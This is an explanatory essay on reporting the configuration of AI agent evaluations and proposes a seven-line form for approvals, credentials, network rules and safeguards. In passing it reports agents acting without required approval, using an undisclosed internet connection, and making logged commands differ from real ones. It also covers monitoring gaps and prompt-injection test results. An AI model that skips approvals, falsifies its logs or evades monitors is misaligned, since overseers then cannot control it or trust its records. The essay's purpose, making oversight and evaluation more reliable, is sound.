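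The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's console log of the request to the email tool contained the entry `approvalRequired: false`. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

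Michael and Roesner conclude that a language model sometimes reviews such requests without the user being aware of it. The draft and the log entry agree, which is strong evidence that approval was skipped. The evidence for a hidden reviewer is weaker. When asked why it had not requested approval, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt, but a model's account of its own product is not reliable evidence of how the product works. The software is closed, and Michael and Roesner acknowledge that they cannot know how it works internally. They also don't report their total number of attempts, so no rate can be calculated from their result. They do not report that Claude sent an email without approval, and an unsent draft does little harm.

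A tester who wrote "every email action needed the user's approval" would have described the approval policy wrongly, despite copying the setting correctly. The error would matter most in a test that counted unrequested actions, because readers would assume that a person had agreed to each one.

Michael and Roesner found a related problem in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. Permission to delete files in a folder did not carry over to new sessions, but an old session still had it when reopened, and they found no way to revoke it within the app. Two testers could therefore see identical settings but have different permissions, depending on whether they had resumed an old session. Codex was more transparent because it had a visible switch for automatic review, which was off by default.

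### The case for publishing run records

Descriptions can be wrong by accident, so some researchers want evaluators to publish their run records. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), who call the record of one run a rollout, audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models to see how each handles events such as crashes, unreadable outputs and failed graders. None of the repositories reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

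The 51 entries include two for one repository, which handles failures in two different ways. In 31 entries, the software dropped failures without a visible count. In 11 it absorbed catastrophic failures into the score, and in 9 it logged them but did not show them next to the result.

Permission settings can cause such failures. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 60, fails 20, and stalls on the other 20 because nobody is there to approve a command. If the software counts the stalled runs as failures, the score is 60%. If it drops them, the score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. In both cases, the reader would not see the stalls or the approval setting that caused them.

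A rollout card, as Masters and colleagues propose it, contains the record and an account of how the evaluators scored it:

- The record holds the task, the state of the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the tool results, any files produced, the timing, and the status of each run, including failures.
- A registry lists every scoring rule applied to the record, with its version where available.
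- A "drops manifest" lists what each score left out, such as excluded runs or ignored fields.
- A statement of release scope tells readers whether they have the full record, a redacted one, or only metadata.

Another group can use the record to apply a different scoring rule without paying to run the agent again. When Masters and colleagues regraded saved outputs, changing only the scoring rule moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points. On MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, a different grader reversed the ranking of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

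Researchers can also use a record to answer questions that the first team never asked. In GAP, a public set of tool-safety runs, Masters and colleagues found that in 20.6% of the cases where an agent's response was certified as safe, the agent had made forbidden tool calls. If the record included approval decisions, a reader could also separate harmful attempts from harmful outcomes.

Some of their evidence supports a weaker claim. They catalogue 37 cases in which two pieces of software give different success rates, costs or timings. The largest gap in success rates, 24.6 points, comes from different prompt templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Rescoring a saved record could not close that gap, because a different template can change the model's answers. Rescoring also cannot show what an agent would have done if an approver had not blocked it.

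### What a run record can miss

Privacy is a good reason to withhold parts of a record. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts from its incidents to protect the organisations affected, and planned to release one with light redactions. Masters and colleagues let evaluators with privacy, licensing or scale constraints publish a redacted or access-controlled record, or only metadata, with the reasons for each omission. Even the most heavily redacted record could still include the configuration, because a permission mode or a network rule seldom reveals anything about a person.

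The risk of contamination is also a reason to limit what evaluators publish, because a full record includes the task and may include files used in grading. Evaluators could give the full record to a trusted body and publish only the settings and approval decisions.

Long records are a problem mainly for the people who have to read them. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Irregular reports that ordinary monitoring tools also flag legitimate actions in cyber evaluations, because the model is supposed to carry out many attacks. The incidents it describes usually happened hundreds of turns into a run. A reader who only wants to check the configuration needs much less than the whole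 log, provided the software records the settings in one place.

The most serious gap in checking which configuration ran is that a log of actions may not contain the network rules. A container digest does not record them either. Anthropic's transcripts included the false instruction that there was no internet access, and the connection was discovered because some models used it. One successful connection to an outside site disproves "no internet access", but no number of runs without one can prove it, because the agents may never have tried to connect.

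Logs can also be incomplete or false. In the same investigation, METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, because containers had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from the real ones. These figures come from one unusual incident and should not be applied to ordinary benchmark runs, but they suggest that the harness should write the log somewhere the agent cannot change it.

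### Checking the environment before a run

Testers can catch some configuration errors before the agent starts by running a script in the agent's environment with its account. The script can try to reach an outside site, list the available keys, attempt a write that should fail, and make a request that should need approval. The results come from the actual environment, so they do not depend on anyone's memory of the setup.

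Anthropic believes that validating every internet access path beforehand would have helped it find its problem sooner. Irregular now wants to recheck evaluations before each run, and notes that a fictional company name can become a real web address after testers have built the scenario. Although both companies are judging with hindsight, their conclusions are fairly convincing because the connection was open from the start and could be found without a sophisticated attack. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more, so the check would have to be automatic.

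US agencies have since recommended similar checks. On 16 October 2026, the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask operators to test controls before using them. After an incident, operators should confirm that logging, monitors and network allowlists work before restarting the agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the agencies as telling operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The practices concern safety rather than publication, but operators who follow them will have test results to report.

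A check covers only the routes it tries and the moment at which it runs. It can also miss intermittent behaviour, such as an approval step that a product sometimes skips. If the harness skipped 10% of approvals at random, a single test request would expose the fault 10% of the time. Twenty independent requests would expose it about 88% of the time:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The script must also start the product exactly as the real run does, because Claude Code and Codex can use different settings in a script than in a terminal session.

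### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that developers give independent evaluators access to systems, staff and documents similar to what an employee has. The evaluators could examine sandboxes and network rules, test whether an agent can get around them, and check whether the agent has more permissions and credentials than its task requires. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

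The argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that outsiders can't easily verify a copy of its systems. Developers keep changing their models, tools and permissions, so a copy prepared for a remote evaluator may already be out of date. Documents can also be too general. For example, Anthropic reports using sandboxing and website allowlists for its internal agents, but says only some of them are sandboxed. An embedded evaluator could find out which ones.

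METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 gives the proposal some support. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's internal monitoring and found that changing a single environment variable caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. The monitoring also missed calls made by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent passes work to. A statement that "internal monitoring was active" would have been true but would have misled readers about what the monitoring covered.

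The pilot tested a safeguard, so it is only indirect evidence that embedded evaluators would find errors in permissions or credentials. The proposal also focuses on agents that developers use internally, not on the tests behind published scores. Its findings can go out of date as the systems change. An evaluator at Anthropic might not have discovered the open connection, because it was in Irregular's environment. To cover such cases, evaluators would also need access to the developer's contractors.

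Embedded evaluators don't necessarily have direct access to every system, either. In the Hugging Face investigation, they could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data themselves. The public also sees only what the contract lets evaluators publish. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary of their separate pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system. The proposal calls for detailed public reports at least every quarter, stating whether any redactions are material to the conclusions.

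### Which check can confirm which setting

The table gives the most that each check could confirm if evaluators carried it out well.

| Part | Run record | Check before the run | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | The mode and each resulting decision, if the harness logs them | How the harness treats the actions tried | The settings, and whether they work as intended |
| Approval policy | Who or what decided each request, if logged | How the approver answers sample requests | The approver's instructions and how staff apply them |
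| Credentials | Those the agent used or displayed | Keys the script can find, and what they open | All access granted, including access the agent never used |
| Execution environment | That a route was open, if the agent used it | Whether the routes tried are open or closed | Network rules, isolation and reset procedures |
| Safeguards | Actions that a filter or monitor blocked or flagged | Whether a known trigger produces a response | Which activity the safeguards cover |

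The record that Masters and colleagues describe would need extra fields to show whether the stated configuration is the one that ran. Its listed contents include tool calls and the state of the environment, but not approval decisions, credentials or network rules. Other groups can add fields to the format, so the obstacle is agreeing on which ones to add.

Run records are the best evidence of what an approver did, and a check before the run is the easiest evidence to get that a network was closed. Neither can show that an agent had no other credentials, because an unused key might be in a folder that neither the agent nor the script opened. An embedded evaluator could look at what the developer had granted, but few benchmark teams will ever host one. Teams without one could still run the script before each test and save its output at the top of the run record. A reader who doubted the words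 "no internet access" could then see which connections the script had tried, when, and whether they had failed.

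## The smallest set of facts that would make findings comparable

Testers can confirm only the settings that someone has written down. A reporting form would list what to record, and several such forms exist or are in draft. Most have no clear place to enter who approved an agent's actions or which accounts the agent held.

### What the existing forms cover

NIST has three relevant drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents AI 200-2, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's goals. It helps evaluators plan tests and is not a reporting form. Comments closed on 6 October.

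*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) presents the third draft, AI 300-1, which has templates for describing datasets and models. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to revise the text, possibly for the last time, before submitting it to a standards body.

AI 800-2 comes closest to agent testing. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), evaluators should document their protocol settings, share evaluation details, consider publishing results for individual test items, and qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. An evaluator could do all of this without mentioning approvals.

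The Princeton researchers also want claims to distinguish agents that work with a person in the loop from agents that work alone. Reports would then cover approvals in the intended deployment, but not in the test, which might have had a different approver or none.

CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote AI 800-2, doesn't appear to have published its own report template. The closest thing is a request on NIST's website that evaluators reporting agent results share how they reviewed their transcripts.

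METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could pose risks by acting autonomously. It covers the number of runs, the elicitation and the token budget, which should be worth at least twice the cost of the human labour for the task. Testers also read the transcripts of failed runs to make sure that the task, the scoring, the infrastructure or the scaffold did not cause the failure. This would catch some approval problems, because a tester would probably notice that the harness had refused a command, but the protocol has no field for reporting the refusal.

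The summary checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* has more than twenty questions for a typical test. Three concern the tested setup: the exact model version, the safety mitigations active during the test, and the elicitation techniques. The checklist has no field for accounts, which is understandable because in the benchmarks the standard mainly addresses, a model often just answers questions.

*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* divides an agent's performance among the model, the scaffold and the "world", which includes the outside information the agent can reach. The framework grew out of claims that AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics. An audit of public reports found that they lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from the environment's. The paper's reporting template has four headings: Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace. "Policy" could cover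 an approval rule, but the abstract doesn't define it.

In the table, "yes" means the form has a field for the item, "partly" means the form covers some of the item, and "no" means it has no such field. A dash means the part graded does not give enough information to choose among these.

| Form | Part graded | Permission mode | Approval policy | Credentials | Environment | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
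| NIST AI 800-2 | Account in Princeton University's comment | – | – | – | – | – |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Abstract | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI 300-1, by Amironesei and Dunietz | Scope and definitions | No | No | – | – | No |
| METR's example protocol | Main protocol | No | No | No | No | No |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Summary checklist | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* | Abstract | – | – | – | Partly ("world") | – |

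Safeguards are the only item marked "yes", and they are also the item that developers and UK AISI report best. The forms may be one reason for this good reporting, although evaluators were reporting safeguards before most of these drafts appeared.

### Why the NIST template stops at the model

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that AI 300-1 covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to later work. The template therefore has no defined field for approval gates or execution policies. A developer could complete it perfectly, and readers still couldn't tell whether the agent needed approval or faced any other restriction before deleting a file.

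Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes even the filters that developers usually ship with it. They consider documentation practices for whole systems less mature and see too little literature to base a standard on. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) records that the original topic included systems as a possibility.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected to the narrower scope. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and said it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems. Existing frameworks disagree about what to include. For example, Zhu and Cai's has six objects, while the one from Gertler and colleagues has fifteen mandatory fields.

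Amironesei and Dunietz also say that NIST has found no principled way to include some components of a system and leave out others. Zhao's comment to NIST suggests a way, which is to ask what decides whether an action the model requests takes effect. The answer would cover the permission mode, the approver and any blocking safeguard, without having to describe the entire system.

### Deriving the minimum

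To stay short, the form includes an item only if changing it could change the finding and a reader could not infer it from the rest of the report. Almost any setting could move a score slightly, so an item meets the first condition only if an experiment, an incident or simple arithmetic shows an effect large enough to mislead someone comparing two studies.

The form below is this reference's own synthesis. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it on real reports.

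| Line | Form of answer | Why it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | "All actions run", "listed actions run, others go to the approver" or "listed actions run, others refused". For a commercial product, add its version, mode and whether the run started from a script | The same product can allow or refuse an edit depending on how the run started |
| Approver | None, scripted yes, scripted no, model or person. For a model, add its name, version and "default" or "changed" instructions. For a person, add what they saw | Adding an approver cut harmful outcomes sharply in tests by Wu and colleagues |
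| Credentials | None, or for each account: its kind, what it can read or change, and "test" or "live". Add "administrator" or "ordinary user" for the machine | Two agents scored lower without an administrator's account in tests by Davidovich and colleagues |
| Environment | Network: none, listed sites or open. Targets: simulated, isolated or live. Reset between runs: yes or no | Agents with internet access have looked up benchmark answers |
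| Safeguards | For each one: off, flags or blocks | A filter that blocks harmful actions lowers the number that take effect |
| Instructions on authority | The exact words about what the agent may do, when to ask and where it is running, or "none" | Instructions to consult people had some of the largest effects in UK AISI's propensity study |
| Event counted | Attempted, approved or took effect | A blocked deletion counts under the first answer but not under the other two |

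The last two lines fall outside the five parts of a configuration. They belong on the list because two tests with identical settings could still produce very different numbers if one team told its agent to ask before acting, or counted only completed harm.

The form omits some useful facts. A container digest helps another team rebuild a test, but a reader can usually compare two results without one. The number of times an approver intervened is left out because it is a result rather than a setting. Readers can often look up a reviewing model's default instructions from its version, so the form records only whether the testers changed them. The model, the tasks and the number of attempts are essential, but the form omits them because reports usually give them elsewhere.

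A completed form would not always earn a "stated" grade under the first section's reading rule, because the form only has to show whether two tests differed in a way that matters.

"None" means the test could have included something but did not. For example, if every tool call ran immediately, the approver was "none". If the harness refuses any call that nobody has approved, the approver should be reported as "scripted no", because a rule decided each request.

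"Not applicable" means that the test contained nothing the line could describe, and authors should give the reason. For example, an agent that could only send simulated emails had no account on a machine, so the choice between administrator and ordinary user does not apply. If authors forgot to record a setting, they should write "unknown", and if they decided not to publish it, they should write "withheld". A reader should treat either answer as a possible difference between two tests.

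### Two invented reports

Suppose two teams test the same model for prompt injection. Both run the same 500 attacks once each, using an email agent with simulated tools. Report A gives an attack success rate of 4% and Report B gives 30%.

Two findings cannot be compared directly if a difference in their settings could explain the whole gap between them, or if nobody can put a limit on the effect of that difference. If the largest plausible effect is smaller than the gap, the findings can be compared with a caveat.

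| Line | Report A (4%) | Report B (30%) | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | Commercial agent, version given, run from a script; reading runs, other actions go to the approver | The team's own harness; all actions run | Forbidden |
| Approver | Model, version given, default instructions | None | Forbidden |
| Credentials | One test mailbox, read and send; no machine account, as the agent had no shell | The same, plus one test file store, read and write | Qualified |
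| Environment | No network, simulated targets, reset each time | The same | Unaffected |
| Safeguards | Off | One scanner, flags only | Qualified |
| Instructions on authority | "Ask before you send anything outside the company" | None | Forbidden |
| Event counted | Took effect | Attempted | Forbidden |

The first two lines describe a single difference, because the permission mode determines whether the approver sees an action. Claude Code's classifier has published miss rates ranging from 5.7% to 81.0%. If the approver in Report A performed similarly, the model could have attempted anywhere from about 5% to 70% of the attacks. Report B's 30% falls within that range, so the model may have behaved identically in both tests.

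The difference in credentials matters less, and a reader can calculate its largest possible effect. Suppose 40 of the 500 attacks needed the file store, which the agent in Report A did not have. Even if all 40 succeeded in Report B, removing them from both reports would leave success rates of 4.3% in Report A and 23.9% in Report B, so the extra account can't explain most of the gap.

The scanner in Report B only alerted staff. It could have lowered the count only if someone stopped a run, and in that case the true gap would be wider. The instruction in Report A might have had no effect on an agent that had already accepted a hostile message, or it might have prevented most attempts. Neither report has evidence of how large this effect could have been, so the two counts cannot be compared.

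The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes between how evaluators generate outputs and how they score them. Prompts and settings may reasonably differ when evaluators want each model's best performance, but scoring should always be comparable. By that standard, the two teams should have counted the same event whatever the purpose of their tests. Team A might be able to correct its count by using its run records to add the attempts that the approver blocked. The new count would still be imperfect, because a refusal can change what the agent tries next.

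A better solution is one extra run of Report A's test. The team would keep the product, mailbox and instructions, replace the reviewing model with a script that always answers yes, and count both attempts and completed attacks. The tools are simulated, so nobody would come to harm. Two possible results show how this separates the model's behaviour from the approver's effect:

- **140 attacks succeed (28%).** The approver had cut the number from 140 to 20, or by 86%. The remaining difference from Report B is two points, which chance could easily produce with 500 attacks. The instruction and the extra account probably made little difference, and the model resisted the attacks poorly in both tests.
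- **30 attacks succeed (6%).** The approver explains only two points of the gap. The model attempted far fewer attacks in Report A's setup, perhaps because of the instruction. Running the test again without the instruction would show how much it mattered.

If the reports had tested different models, the teams would need to run each model in the other's configuration. One extra run would not be enough, because an approver may catch one model's attempts more easily than the other's. With all four results, a reader could see whether the same model did better in both.

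Authors already have a place to publish such runs. The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a question about results under alternative testing conditions.

### The cost to authors

Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation takes time and money, usually in proportion to its volume. They also report that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expect standard practices to reduce the effort of writing and reading it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes a similar case for developers, who often write model reports on tight commercial schedules. A common form spares them from deciding under pressure what readers need.

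Filling in seven lines should take little work compared with running the test. METR designed its example protocol for a small team with about a month and a budget of a few million dollars. A developer with dozens of tests could fill in the form once for each group of tests that share a configuration and note the exceptions, much as Anthropic does for safeguards. A harness could also fill in most of the lines automatically.

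For a small academic team, the main work is finding the answers, which could take an afternoon if the team has to list the keys in its environment or work out which mode a product used by default. If the team cannot establish an answer, it can write "unknown", which takes no effort and still warns the reader.

### The risk of false confidence

A completed form may look more reliable than it is. Zhao describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. In one case, the agent's chat interface records a confirmation under a user's account and the email is sent, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record that anyone authorised that recipient and attachment. The firm would have written "approver: person" on the form in good faith.

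In the same example, the firm's settings file includes an approval step, which establishes what should happen but not what happened to any particular email. Zhao therefore wants anyone making a claim about an agent to name the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes those records.

The reliability of a log depends heavily on who writes it. Zhao cites an experiment in which a harness kept its own log, protected by a hash chain, where each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one. A hash chain can expose later changes to an entry but not events that were never recorded. The chain revealed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

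Authors could reduce this problem by labeling each answer "set", "logged" or "checked". "Set" would mean the answer comes from the configuration, and "logged" would mean the harness recorded it during the run. "Checked" would mean someone tested it or compared it with a record that neither the agent nor the harness could change. Most academic teams could write "logged" for the approver and "checked" for the network with little extra work. Zhao's approach is untested, and its example uses invented records.

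Different answers on two forms can give readers a good reason to reject a comparison, but matching answers, even accurate ones, don't guarantee that it is fair. The teams may still have used different attacks, reasoning budgets or graders. The same agent also often produces different outcomes under identical conditions, which is why the Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their reliability study.

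### Credentials without secrets

Amironesei and Dunietz accept that information useful for judging whether a model suits a purpose can also be useful to malicious actors. For the form, the risk is greatest in the lines on credentials and safeguards. Authors can describe what an account allows without identifying it:

| Situation | What the report can state | What the authors keep back |
|---|---|---|
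| Test mailbox | One token, read and send, for one test account with invented messages; no other keys present | The token, the address and the text of the attack |
| Live outside service | One live account with an ordinary user's rights; service name withheld | The company, the login and the weakness the agent found |
| Blocking filter | One filter on tool calls, blocks | Its thresholds and the inputs that got past it |

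The first entry shows that a hijacked agent could have forwarded messages, which anyone could guess from a test of an email agent. It doesn't show how to hijack the agent. The exact wording of the instructions on authority could occasionally reveal sensitive details, such as the name of an internal system, which authors can replace with a description.

The objection is stronger for agents that a company uses in its own operations, because a public statement that an agent can deploy code to production identifies a valuable target. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a workable compromise. The developer omits sensitive details from the public report, gives them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. For a credential, the developer could publish "write access to production systems, details withheld", and the institute could confirm that it had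 seen the full list and that the description was accurate.

### Who could require the form

The form could help meet existing requirements in European law. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. Zhao reports that the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for some uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim, so a company could keep extensive logs that never show who approved an action.

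The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with testing more directly. According to the International Network, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means test results carry over to real conditions. Evaluators would struggle to demonstrate this for an agent without comparing the test's approver and accounts with those in deployment, and another team would need to know the test's approver and accounts to reproduce the result. The seven lines would therefore be a natural way to meet the requirement, although the network's description doesn't mention permissions or approvals.

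A US state law that required outside audits could cover developers who have no other reason to use the form. The law or its guidance would need to name the settings, because an auditor who only had to confirm that a developer had run its tests could approve a report with all seven lines missing.

NIST could add fields for the approver and credentials without rewriting AI 300-1, because the draft allows "profiles" that extend its basic templates. To create a profile for agents, though, NIST would first have to relax its decision to leave systems out. Use of the draft is voluntary, as it would be for any standard based on it. If the standards committees accept the draft, they could change it, and NIST would be one of many participants.

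Buyers can act sooner, since a procurement team could require the form with any test results a vendor submits. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the US government, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain it. Contract negotiations are a good time to ask both questions because a vendor that wants the sale has a reason to answer.

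Conferences could add the lines to the reproducibility checklists that machine learning researchers already use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites those checklists, and the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials, as evidence that shared standards can help a field. A conference can influence academic papers, but developers don't submit most system cards to one.

Benchmark maintainers probably have the easiest task. They can build the seven lines into the software that runs the benchmark, fill in the fixed answers themselves, and decline to list a score if the rest are missing. For a benchmark with simulated tools and no approval step, a team submitting a new model would have almost nothing to add. A team that had put a guard model in front of the tools would report it on the approver line, and the maintainers could list that score separately.
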